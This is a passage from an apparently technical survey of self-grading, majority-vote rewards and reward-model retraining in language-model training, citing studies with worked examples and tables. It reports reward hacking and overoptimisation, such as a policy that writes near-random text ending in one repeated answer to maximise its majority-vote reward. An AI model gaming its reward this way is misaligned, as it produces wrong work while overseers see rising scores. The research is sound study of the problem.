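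The gap leads to higher accuracy only if training teaches the model to write answers like the accepted ones. If the trained model is at most ε less accurate than the accepted answers, its accuracy rises by at least the gap minus ε. Accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to grading, for instance because fine-tuning teaches the model to put its final answer in the required format. Comparing accuracy before and after training can therefore make self-grading look more useful than it is.

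### Filtering round after round

If training reproduces the accepted answers perfectly and the grader stays the same, the model in the example starts its second round at 64% accuracy. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, so accuracy rises to 83%, 93% and 97% after the next three rounds.

This assumes that every wrong answer has the same 30% chance of acceptance. Suppose instead that 2 of the 60 points of wrong answers are of a kind that the grader always accepts. Each type of answer then grows or shrinks with its own acceptance rate. After *t* rounds, the shares of correct, ordinary wrong and always-accepted wrong answers are in the proportion

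40 × 0.8^t : 58 × 0.3^t : 2 × 1^t

| Round | Correct (%) | Ordinary wrong (%) | Always-accepted wrong (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 58 | 2 |
| 1 | 62 | 34 | 4 |
| 2 | 78 | 16 | 6 |
| 4 | 87 | 2 | 11 |
| 8 | 77 | 0 | 23 |
| 14 | 47 | 0 | 53 |
| 20 | 19 | 0 | 81 |

Accuracy peaks at 87% after four rounds. By then the ordinary wrong answers have nearly disappeared, and the grader accepts 87% of the wrong answers that remain but still only 80% of the correct ones. Accuracy then falls with every round, and by round 14 most of the model's answers are wrong. An audit before training would barely have revealed the problem, because the wrong answers that the grader always accepts raise its initial false-positive rate only from 30% to 32%.

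Real loops rarely run for 14 rounds, and no model imitates its training data perfectly. Training also changes how a self-grading model grades. The model might learn to reject the bad answers, or training on them might make it more confident that they are right.

### How large the gap is in practice

Song and colleagues measured the gap in Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and graded each answer once. In one method, the grade was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". In another, the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In a third, the model compared answers in a knockout tournament.

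On math problems, the smallest models had no positive gap under nearly all of these methods, even though they solved some of the problems. When models graded by writing out their reasoning and giving a score, the relative gap grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation used to pretrain the model. The absolute gap showed no such trend. When one model graded another's answers, the gap was larger with a stronger grader and smaller with a stronger writer, whose mistakes are harder to spot.

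How much self-grading helped depended as much on the task as on the model's size. Qwen2 72B answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and filtering its answers by its own grades changed this by less than a percentage point. The same model solved only 8.8% of four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, but about 26% of its filtered answers were correct. Qwen2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing on Sudoku. Checking a filled grid is easy in principle, but it takes several steps of reasoning that the smaller models apparently couldn't carry out.

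The gap also shrinks as the loop repeats. Song and colleagues ran the loop on grade-school math with four Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. When the grade was the probability of "Correct", the gap disappeared after one round. Over the rounds, the models became more likely to solve a problem at least once in a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. They were losing rare correct answers, possibly because they couldn't recognize them as correct.

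*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. It tested whether 14 models could pick the best of several of their own answers to questions on math, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions. In all but two of the tests, the chosen answers were not significantly better than answers picked at random. On grade-school math, Llama 2 70B Chat scored 36.6% when it chose and 42.5% when answers were picked at random, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 94.3% when it chose and 93.6% at random.

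The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A gap of one or two points is hard to tell from zero in a test of this size, and the strongest models that Jiang and colleagues tested had small positive gaps on nearly every task. Jiang and colleagues also used sampling settings that favored the models' most probable answers, which left less variety to choose from. In a follow-up, they replaced wrong answers with more obvious mistakes, such as a number 100 times too large, and the models chose better. This suggests that the models could compare answers but had trouble recognizing their own plausible mistakes. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024. Larger models did better in both papers, which suggests that current ones would also do better.

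Combining several grading methods can widen the gap. In *Mind the Gap*, three methods used separately with Qwen2 72B each gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points.

### Recognizing facts and recalling them

Checking a trivia answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it, which helps explain the near-zero gap, but a model can sometimes recognize a fact it cannot recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to tell true statements of a fact from false ones before they could produce the fact when asked. When training moved on to unrelated material, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. A gap therefore exists for facts that a model has seen too rarely to recall,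 and it usually closes with more exposure.

Leading models show the same pattern. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct final score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. More reasoning effort did not close the gap. By the formula above, keeping only the scores it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the researchers supplied the incorrect scores, and a model may find its own wrong guess more convincing. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether a self-training loop could exploit the gap.

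A model that grades its own answers also tends to accept outdated ones. When the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. Outdated answers do limited harm in a training loop if the model seldom writes them, but self-grading can't filter out those that do appear.

Using a grader from another company helps less than it might seem to, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each more than 90% accurate on questions about stock-market closing prices, but they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

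### Majority vote as the reward

A policy can grade its own answers without a separate judging step by sampling many answers to a problem and treating the most common one as correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used this method as the reward in reinforcement learning. The policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, generated 32 solutions to each problem. A solution earned 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise.

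They trained on three sets of math problems and tested on three competitions that were not in the training data. At its best, the policy was about twice as accurate as the starting model on all three training sets. On two of them it matched a policy trained with the answer key. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final performance achieved by training with the answer key.

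After 400 to 600 steps on DAPO, accuracy began to fall. Around the same time, the majority-vote reward jumped toward its maximum and the policy moved sharply away from the starting model. The policy now wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes the reward, because the policy's answers to each problem all match. Training for longer on one of the easier sets led to a similar collapse.

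The early gains call for some caution because they come from a single model that also improved with random rewards, so almost any training signal might have produced some of them. The collapse is harder to dismiss because the policy trained with the answer key kept improving.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse:

- Stopping at the peak, which they could locate with labels for just 1% of the problems.
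- Taking the majority votes once, from the starting model, and keeping them fixed. This was stable and worked about as well as updating the votes during training.
- Training only on the easiest third of the problems, which a developer can pick without labels by how large the majority is.

The second result is the most informative. Fixed votes did not hold the policy back, which suggests that new votes from an improving policy are not much better than old ones.

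### Sharpening

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that rewards based on majority votes and rewards based on confidence ultimately have the same effect, which researchers call sharpening. The policy becomes even more likely to give the answers it was already most likely to give, so it gets questions right more often when those answers are correct and wrong more often when they are not.

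When the reward is the policy's own log-probability, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by e^(log probability/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. The multiplication raises each probability to the power 1 + 1/β, which squares it when β is 1. Suppose a question has two possible answers, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Whether or not the more likely answer is correct, its probability rises to 69% after one round of squaring and rescaling, 84% after two and 96% after three.

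Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on half of its questions and 10% of the time on the other half, where some wrong answer is more common than the right one. Its average accuracy is 40%. Complete sharpening takes the first half to 100% and the second to zero, which raises the average to 50% and helps a user who asks once. But before training, the model would have solved about 98% of the questions at least once in 32 attempts, and afterward it solves only 50% however often it tries.

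He and colleagues found that performance rose and then fell with every reward of this kind they tried, and that the timing depended mainly on the starting model, not on training settings. However, training on small sets of problems didn't cause a collapse even when the answers the model initially favored were all wrong, so the method may suit brief training on the specific questions a user wants answered. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of one competition. The policy settled on an answer to each problem and stopped changing.

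### Why more problems can cause a collapse

Sharpening on each question separately can't explain why a policy would give the same answer to every question, or why this happens only with large training sets. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) reports that He and colleagues found training stable with up to 128 problems, but that sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. Ding attributes this to the problems sharing the network's parameters.

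In Ding's model, every problem has two possible answers, + and −. If the policy gives + with probability *p* and takes a majority vote among three samples, training changes the log-odds of + in proportion to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when *p* is above one half and negative below it, so the more likely answer becomes even more likely. Each problem's log-odds also depend on one shared parameter that moves all problems toward + or all toward −. In a real network, this parameter could correspond to a preference for a certain number or for short answers. With *N* problems, each problem's own parameter receives 1/*N* of the training signal, but all *N* problems contribute to the shared parameter's signal.

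If half the problems lean toward + and half toward −, their contributions to the shared parameter cancel. But suppose chance tilts it slightly toward +. Problems that lean toward + then push a little harder, and those that lean toward − push a little less, so the tilt grows. This continues until the separate problems have become confident in their own answers, which takes longer when there are more of them. Collapse follows if the tilt grows large enough first, which happens when the number of problems exceeds roughly

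ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln[F* / F(start)])

Here δ is the size of the initial tilt, λ is how strongly each problem depends on the shared parameter, F(start) is the value of F for the leading answer at the start of training, and F* is the maximum of F, about 0.096. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the limit is about 900 problems if the leading answers start at 62%, and about 8,000 if they start at 73%. If they start above 79%, the model predicts no collapse with any number of problems. This agrees with the finding that training on easier problems is safer.

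Ding also trained a small transformer on its own majority votes. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The theory's predictions, made before training, ranked the runs by risk but were right about whether a run would collapse no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse. A bonus for giving varied answers across problems stopped the policy from settling on a single answer, but the instability moved to another shared pattern and accuracy still suffered.

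### Self-rewarding models and their guarantees

Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. In this approach, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, then acts as an LLM judge and scores them. The best and worst answers form a preference pair for direct preference optimization, and the updated model repeats the process. Several teams have reported improvements over the first few rounds and smaller gains after that.

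The grader's task is easier in this design than in the tests in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*. Jiang and colleagues point out that a judge that can't identify the single best of several similar answers may still tell the best from the worst. They suspect that the returns diminish because a model that judges no better than it writes can't keep improving at both.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer the strongest theoretical support so far. They prove that repeated rounds can rescue a model from a poor start. Their reward is the model's own log-probability for an answer, not a judge's score. Let *n* be the number of training pairs per round and *T* the number of rounds. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own favorite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

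1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

The number κ is the average of one divided by the probability of the starting model's most likely answer, so it is large when the model is unsure. Its influence shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√*n*. Fu and colleagues show that after only one round, any method can fail on a substantial share of prompts when κ is about as large as *n*.

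The proof relies on three assumptions. The class of models considered must contain the ideal policy for the training objective. The model must give its top-ranked answer a probability of at least *c* on every prompt and in every round. That answer must also always lead the second-ranked one by a margin of at least γ.

The second assumption is hard to satisfy for long answers. If a model gives each token of a 500-token answer a probability of 99%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.7%. At 90% per token, the probability is about 1 in 10^23, and the bound is useless with any realistic amount of data. The assumption also covers every future round, so the theorem assumes some of the stability it is meant to explain.

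More importantly, the theorem does not establish whether the model's favorite answer is correct. In the two-answer example, a model whose probability of giving a wrong answer rises from 60% to 96% has succeeded by this measure. Fu and colleagues describe the early rounds as building internal consistency, which is what they prove. This guarantees better answers only when the model's favorites are mostly right.

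### Logic puzzles with and without an answer key

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, June 2026) gives the clearest comparison between self-grading and grading with an answer key. It uses puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. The solver has to work out who is who, and a program can check the solution.

Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and graded every solution 16 times. A solution counted as good if the share of favorable grades reached a threshold, and as bad if the share of unfavorable grades did. The researchers discarded the rest, then trained each model on pairs of good and bad solutions. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight. The table gives accuracy in percent, using the best of four thresholds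 for self-grading. In the revision method, the model criticizes and rewrites its own solutions, and each training pair is a solution it rejected and the rewrite it accepted.

| Model | Before training | Self-grading | Self-grading with revision | Answer key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

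The smallest model barely improved at one threshold, from 7.8% to 8.4%, and the other three thresholds left it worse than before training. The 4-billion-parameter model improved by 31.2% in relative terms. With revision, the largest model scored within a point of what answer-key training achieved, a much smaller gap than the other two models had.

Grading partly explains the difference between the two smaller models. On a sample of 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the wrong ones, while the smallest model accepted 16 correct and 15 wrong. After one round of training, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 31 correct solutions and only 9 wrong ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that a training loop can improve the grader along with the answers, which the fixed-grader example above leaves out.

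Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs a base accuracy of about 30% on these puzzles for its grades to help more than they hurt. The evidence for that number is weak, because their Gemma models started at 8%, 31% and 48%, and a threshold anywhere between 8% and 31% would fit equally well. They also tested Qwen2.5 7B, which started at 17% and rose to 19% when trained on its own grades, compared with 31% when trained with the answer key. In *Mind the Gap*, a model that solved under 9% of its Sudoku puzzles had one of the largest gaps. How well a model grades is probably a better guide to whether its grades will help than how often it solves the puzzles.

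More rounds of self-grading helped the 4-billion-parameter model, but less each time. Accuracy went from 40.7% to 43.3% and then 44.1%, and moving from easier to harder puzzles gave 44.8%. Those figures are probably a little optimistic, because each uses the threshold that turned out best, which a developer without an answer key couldn't identify. Replacing the third round of self-grading with a round of answer-key training raised accuracy to 52.6%, so the model could still improve a lot when its own grades had nearly stopped helping.

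The same model improved less outside the puzzles. After training on 20,000 examples based on general reasoning questions, many of which have no checkable answer, it gained 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 points on word problems with tables. It didn't improve on grade-school math.

### Whether self-training adds knowledge

Self-grading can help a model make better use of what it already knows. If a model finds the right answer in one attempt out of three and can recognize it, it will be right more often when it samples and checks several answers than when it answers once. Training can then make its single answers nearly as good as the checked ones. This requires no labelers, and the improvement can carry over to harder questions. In the logic study, the 4-billion-parameter model trained only on puzzles with two or three people but roughly doubled its accuracy on puzzles with six to eight, from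 10% to 20%.

The results with repeated attempts suggest that this improvement was not a new ability. Over three rounds, the model's accuracy in one attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. On MATH-500, accuracy in one attempt rose from 75.8% to 78.3%, and the share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 93.8% to 94.0%. The model became more likely to write solutions it could already find. In *Mind the Gap*, success over many attempts declined.

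None of these experiments shows a model acquiring knowledge from its own grades, but they don't prove that it can't. Thirty-two attempts give only a rough measure of what a model can solve. A solution that a model finds once in 10,000 attempts is out of reach in practice, so a loop that made it common would add something useful even if the model could already produce it. Qi and colleagues also don't report 32-attempt results for answer-key training, so it isn't clear that correct labels would have done better on this measure.

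Self-grading may also work better for reasoning than for facts. A model can work out consequences of what it already knows, check them and train on the results, just as a person can learn something by doing a calculation. It can't work out the score of a basketball game that never appeared in its training data, and if it keeps making the same guess, a majority vote will reward that guess. He et al. see more promise in checks that are easier than the task itself. In their early tests of such checks, performance kept improving without the usual collapse.

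## Retraining the reward model between rounds

A reward model with fixed weights can become less accurate during training because the policy starts writing answers that the reward model scores less reliably. Developers usually address this by retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers. How well this works depends on who labels those answers and how much of the old data the developers keep.

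### Why a fixed reward model loses accuracy

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the reward model's loss of accuracy to the answers it was trained on. Training finds the reward model that best matches people's preferences on the first policy's answers. Once the policy changes, a different reward model would usually match people's preferences on the new answers better. More labels on the first policy's answers don't identify that better model, so training can miss the best policy even with unlimited data of this kind.

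Suppose an answer's quality depends only on its length and equals 10x − x² for an answer of x hundred words. Quality peaks at 500 words. The reward model can learn only a straight line, and the first policy writes answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, with qualities of 9, 16 and 21. The line that best fits these answers rises by 6 points per hundred words, so a policy trained against it keeps writing longer answers. At around 800 words, each extra hundred lowers quality by about 6 points, while the reward still rises by 6. Refitting the line to answers of 700 to 900 words corrects the error there, but the new line wrongly scores a 200-word answer below a 100-word one. Real reward models can learn curves, but a curve fitted only to short answers may still be wrong about long ones.

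Gupta and Joshi cite a result from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which fifteen language models solved problems and judged one another's solutions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model got wrong at least once, which limits the influence of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models' wrong solutions more often contain obvious faults, such as contradictions. A stronger model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake.

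The effect on filtering is large. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and catches 68% of wrong ones. Filtering then raises the accuracy of a policy's answers from 40% to 68%. If the policy later reaches 80%, the same judge would raise that to 93% if it still caught 68% of wrong answers, but only to 83% if it caught 17%. A better judge may not solve the problem. When strong models wrote the solutions, filtering with GPT-4o gained at most about 10 points, not much more than filtering with the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

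These figures compare different models, not one policy at different stages of training, and there is less evidence from training itself. Gupta and Joshi describe a weak judge that graded medical answers against lists of criteria. Of the criteria it newly marked as met as training went on, the share it marked wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a fixed judge's scores stayed accurate throughout a 100-step training run. The researchers compared the rewards for all 25,600 of the policy's answers with an answer key that the judge had no access to. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy, and longer answers earned no extra reward. The run was short and the policy had only 1.7 billion parameters, but the result shows that a fixed judge's scores don't always become less accurate during training.

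### Four rounds with a simulated labeler

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining the reward model over four rounds. As in the single-round experiments described earlier, a large "gold" reward model replaced human labelers and measured the policy's true progress. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the reward models under test had 70 or 160 million.

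In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold scorer labeled which was better. The researchers trained a new reward model on the labels, then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty.

With all the labels kept and the policy restarted each round, the reward model's scores moved closer to the gold scores from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at that distance. A divergence of 200 is extreme, since picking the best of 60,000 answers gives a divergence of only 10. Most methods gained little after the third round, and every method still showed some overoptimization after the fourth. In every round, the spread of the reward model's scores also moved away again from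 the spread of the gold scores at high divergence, and the average scores partly hid this mismatch.

The researchers compared three ways to choose the reward model's training data. Keeping every round's labels worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the newest 1,000 pairs also prevented the collapse seen in the first round, so fresh answers helped even without more data. Drawing 1,000 pairs from all the rounds did only slightly better than using the newest 1,000, so the advantage of keeping everything probably comes mostly from having four times as many pairs by the fourth round.

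Combining reward models from different rounds was less useful than keeping all the data. With 70 million parameters, averaging the models' scores or their weights gave no clear advantage over using the newest model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest of them nearly matched the results of keeping all the data.

Where the policy restarted each round mattered more. Returning to the original starting policy was the most reliable option, although it discards the previous round's progress. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round and gave less varied answers, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. As a compromise, some runs started from a blend of the policy's weights before and after the previous round's training. These runs improved steadily, except for those that had overoptimized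 most, which did not recover.

Retraining the reward model in rounds isn't guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues consider a reward model stable if retraining it on the answers of a policy optimized against it would leave it unchanged. A known theorem guarantees steady progress toward such a model, but only if a small change in the reward model causes a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning generally doesn't meet that condition.

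Like the single-round experiments, the simulation can't reveal the gold scorer's own errors. The simulated labels also stay equally reliable as the policy improves, whereas Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that real labelers may find a stronger policy's mistakes harder to see.

Developers can retrain the reward model more often than once per full training run. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), an expert model grades fresh answers every few hundred steps, and the reward model trains on those grades. The policy then continues training instead of restarting. Results were similar across a reasonable range of retraining intervals. Frequent retraining may make restarts less necessary, because the policy has less time to exploit each version of the reward model.

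*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model and the policy, using a simulator to choose between answers. Versions that updated the policy directly, without a reward model, performed worse. The researchers also had to add a small positive constant to every training signal to prevent a late collapse, because fresh labels alone did not keep training stable. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also updates its scorer in every iteration, adjusting it on one part of the data before using it to score the rest.

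### Retraining on the reward model's own labels

In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) had a reward model label most of its own training data, because new human labels are expensive. They first trained it on 15% of a dataset's labels, then had it estimate the probability that each answer in the remaining pairs was good. At first, they kept only pairs in which one answer scored above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. In a later round, they kept pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.3. After each selection, they retrained the model on the pairs it had labeled.

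The table shows the percentage of held-out labels that the reward models agreed with, averaged over three base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

| Dataset | 15% of the labels | After self-labeling | All the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 57.5 | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| Summarization | 59.0 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 63.5 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| Stack Overflow | 67.6 | 70.0 | 69.4 |

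Self-labeling added 7.9 points on average and ended 0.3 points below training on all the labels. The first round brought the largest gain. More human labels still helped. On HH-RLHF, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B reached 68.6% starting from 15% of the labels and 71.8% starting from 60%.

The held-out labels came from people, or from GPT-4 for UltraFeedback. The test could therefore have shown whether a reward model was only becoming more confident in its own mistakes, but it could not have detected mistakes that the labelers also made. It also provides little evidence about drift, because all the pairs came from fixed datasets. Huang and colleagues trained policies only after the reward models were finished, and used GPT-4 to judge the results.

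Keeping only confident labels can preserve a bias even when every label kept is right. In the earlier two-feature example, correctness added 1.0 to the score and written-out steps added 1.5. A correct answer with steps scores 2.5 higher than a wrong one without them, and no other kind of pair has a gap above 1.5. A filter that requires a gap of at least 2 therefore keeps only correctly labeled pairs. But the better answer in each of these pairs has both correctness and steps in its favor, so training on them can't teach the reward model to weight correctness more and steps less.

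### Treating newer answers as better

In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) get preference labels by assuming that training improves the policy. After each update, they pair the new policy's answer to a prompt with the old policy's answer and label the new one as preferred. They drop pairs in which the existing reward model scores the old answer much higher. They then retrain the reward model on the remaining pairs, mixed with pairs it labeled before the first update.

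In one experiment, researchers updated a policy, Llama 3 8B Instruct, twice and retrained the reward model in between. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a policy's answers with its own, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. Three updates with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%, despite using 50% more prompts to train the policy. The retrained reward model was also better for training a different policy, Mistral 7B, which reached a win rate of 46.8%, compared with 42.0% using the original reward model.

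The reward model's average score on the original RewardBench rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. The whole gain came from the reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. That category includes the flawed math pairs described earlier, so the gain is only weak evidence that the reward model got better at judging correctness.

The labeling rule fails in the situation that retraining is supposed to correct. If the policy has learned to exploit a flaw in the reward model, its newer answers may be worse, but the rule still labels them as preferred. The filter won't remove these pairs, because it relies on the same reward model, which scores the newer answers highly. GPT-4's judgments could reveal the exploit only if GPT-4 doesn't overrate those answers too. The policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2 became about 15% longer. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overoptimize if the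 rounds continue without limit.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model at every training step on the current policy's answers. It uses the reward model's own scores to label answers as positive or negative examples, and discards ambiguous ones. This keeps the training data current, but a wrong answer with a high score becomes a positive example.

### How a perfect checker's score can fall

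A developer might retrain a reward model because it scores poorly when tested on fresh answers. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show that this test score can fall because the policy has improved, even if the reward model still judges answers perfectly.

They study tasks in which success requires two conditions. For example, a solution to a GSM8K problem might have to put its final answer in a box and also get the answer right. Suppose one checker looks only for the box. To test it, a developer collects fresh answers and measures how often the checker scores a successful answer above a failed one, with ties counted as half. Let *q* be the share of failed answers that do have a box. The checker's measured score is then

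(1 − q) × A(own) + q × A(cross)

A(own) is how often the checker ranks a successful answer above one without a box, and A(cross) is how often it ranks a successful answer above a wrong one with a box. A perfect box checker has an A(own) of 1 and an A(cross) of 0.5, because answers that both have a box tie. Its measured score is 1 − q/2.

In the GSM8K experiment, training raised the share of boxed answers from 42% to 98% and the share of fully successful answers from 30% to 65%. For every 100 answers, this gives:

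| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boxed and correct | 30 | 65 |
| Boxed but wrong | 12 | 33 |
| No box | 58 | 2 |
| Share of failures with a box (*q*) | 12/70 = 0.17 | 33/35 = 0.94 |
| Perfect box checker's score | 0.91 | 0.53 |

The published values are 0.92 and 0.52, averaged over separate sets of answers. A learned box checker fell from 0.92 to 0.51, but it still ranked successful answers above answers without a box more than 99% of the time.

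We can learn almost nothing about the checker from its score after training. A checker that ranked every answer without a box above every successful one would also score 0.53 if it ranked the successful answer first in 56% of the other pairs. Those other pairs make up 94% of the total, and 0.94 × 0.56 is 0.53.

Choosing checkers by this score can favor a worse checker. A box checker whose output also partly tracks whether the answer is correct will have an A(cross) above 0.5. When *q* is close to 1, this small advantage can outweigh mistakes about the box. Cieślak and Łubiński found this in an engine-design task where 97% of the failed designs met the feasibility condition. An imperfect feasibility checker scored 0.532, while a perfect one would have scored 0.515.

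### Keeping old failures in the training data

Retraining in response to a low score can damage a good checker. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with language models that design programs for analyzing heart recordings on small devices. Each design had to work well within limits on time and memory. The original checker, trained on the starting policies' designs, identified violations perfectly. After training, the policies rarely broke the limits, so the new designs contained few or no examples of violations.

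The researchers used two kinds of checker, a small neural network and a set of decision trees. They retrained the checker in three ways and tested it on designs from the starting policies. The table shows how well it separated designs within the limits from those outside them. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training data for the checker | Llama, network | Llama, trees | Phi, network | Phi, trees |
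| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original data | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New designs, labeled for overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| New designs, labeled for staying within the limits | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| The same, plus an equal number of old designs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Labels for overall success did the most damage because they trained the checker to mix the two conditions. Correct labels for the limits prevented most of this damage. Some remained because a checker can't learn where a limit lies from designs that almost never exceed it. Adding the old designs to the training data restored perfect accuracy in all four cases.

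When the researchers used the checker retrained on overall success to help pick the best of 16 designs, violations also rose by 1 to 6 percentage points and the success rate fell by 2 to 6 points. A rule that retrained the checker whenever its measured score fell by 0.05 would have replaced the perfect original checker in all four cases.

The old data has to include the kind of failure the checker is meant to detect. In a separate test on short online comments, a checker for annoyed comments scored 0.545 when its training data included only eight comments that failed its condition. Adding 80 random examples raised the score to 0.550, while adding 80 that failed the condition raised it to 0.606.

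A developer can fix the test the same way, by comparing successful answers only with failures that don't meet the condition the checker is supposed to detect, rather than with all failures. These failures become harder to find as the policy improves. If 96% of failures already meet the condition, finding 100 that don't takes about 2,500 labeled failures. Reusing old failures avoids most of that labeling, provided the checker handles old and new failures similarly.

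The formula is exact, but the amount of damage in large reward models is uncertain. The retraining experiments used small checkers and a condition a program can compute, and none retrained a language-model verifier during reinforcement learning. A falling score can also be a real warning. In another engine-design test, a search against a learned checker produced designs that the checker rated 99.99% likely to be feasible, but only 1.8% were feasible. Labels for overall success can't distinguish this case from one where a falling score is harmless, so the developer needs trusted labels for feasibility itself.

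## Training toward goals without an answer key

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Many of those goals, such as honesty, good judgment and harmlessness, have no answer key. A reader can tell whether an answer sounds honest, but not always whether it leaves out something important. Two doctors may disagree about whether medical advice showed good judgment, and the harm from bad advice may appear months later. Developers therefore train toward these goals with learned scorers, which make the kinds of errors described so far.

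Such errors are also harder to notice without an answer key. In the mathematics experiments above, researchers could check answers against a key, so they saw that accuracy was falling while reward rose. A developer training for honesty has no key to check against and sees only that reward is rising.

### Correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out what that developer can and can't learn from training. They divide a policy's answers into correct answers, accepted errors (false positives) and rejected answers. Rewards are 1 or 0, and they assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. If *p* is the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and *q* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then

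average reward = p, and correctness = p(1 − q)

Suppose *p* rises from 50% to 60% while *q* rises from 20% to 40%. The reward goes up by 10 points, but correctness falls from 40% to 36%. Over any short stretch of training, correctness falls when

p × (increase in q) > (1 − q) × (increase in p)

The left side is the loss from errors making up a larger share of the accepted answers, and the right side is the gain from the verifier accepting more answers.

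Accepted errors can displace correct answers even though both earn the same reward, partly because training reinforces common answers more than rare ones. In the simplest case that Moya and colleagues consider, the policy chooses among three answers: a correct one, an accepted error and a rejected error. If it writes the accepted error 60% of the time and the other two 20% each, training pushes the accepted error up three times as hard as the correct answer, and the correct answer becomes rarer from the start.

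The other reason is that correct answers and errors share features. Suppose a confident tone is more common in correct answers than in rejected ones, and more common still in accepted errors. Reinforcing correct answers then also spreads the confident tone, and the errors with it. This effect can also reverse and make errors rarer. Both effects change as the policy changes, so if the share of errors is growing at one moment, it won't necessarily keep growing.

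### What the training record can't reveal

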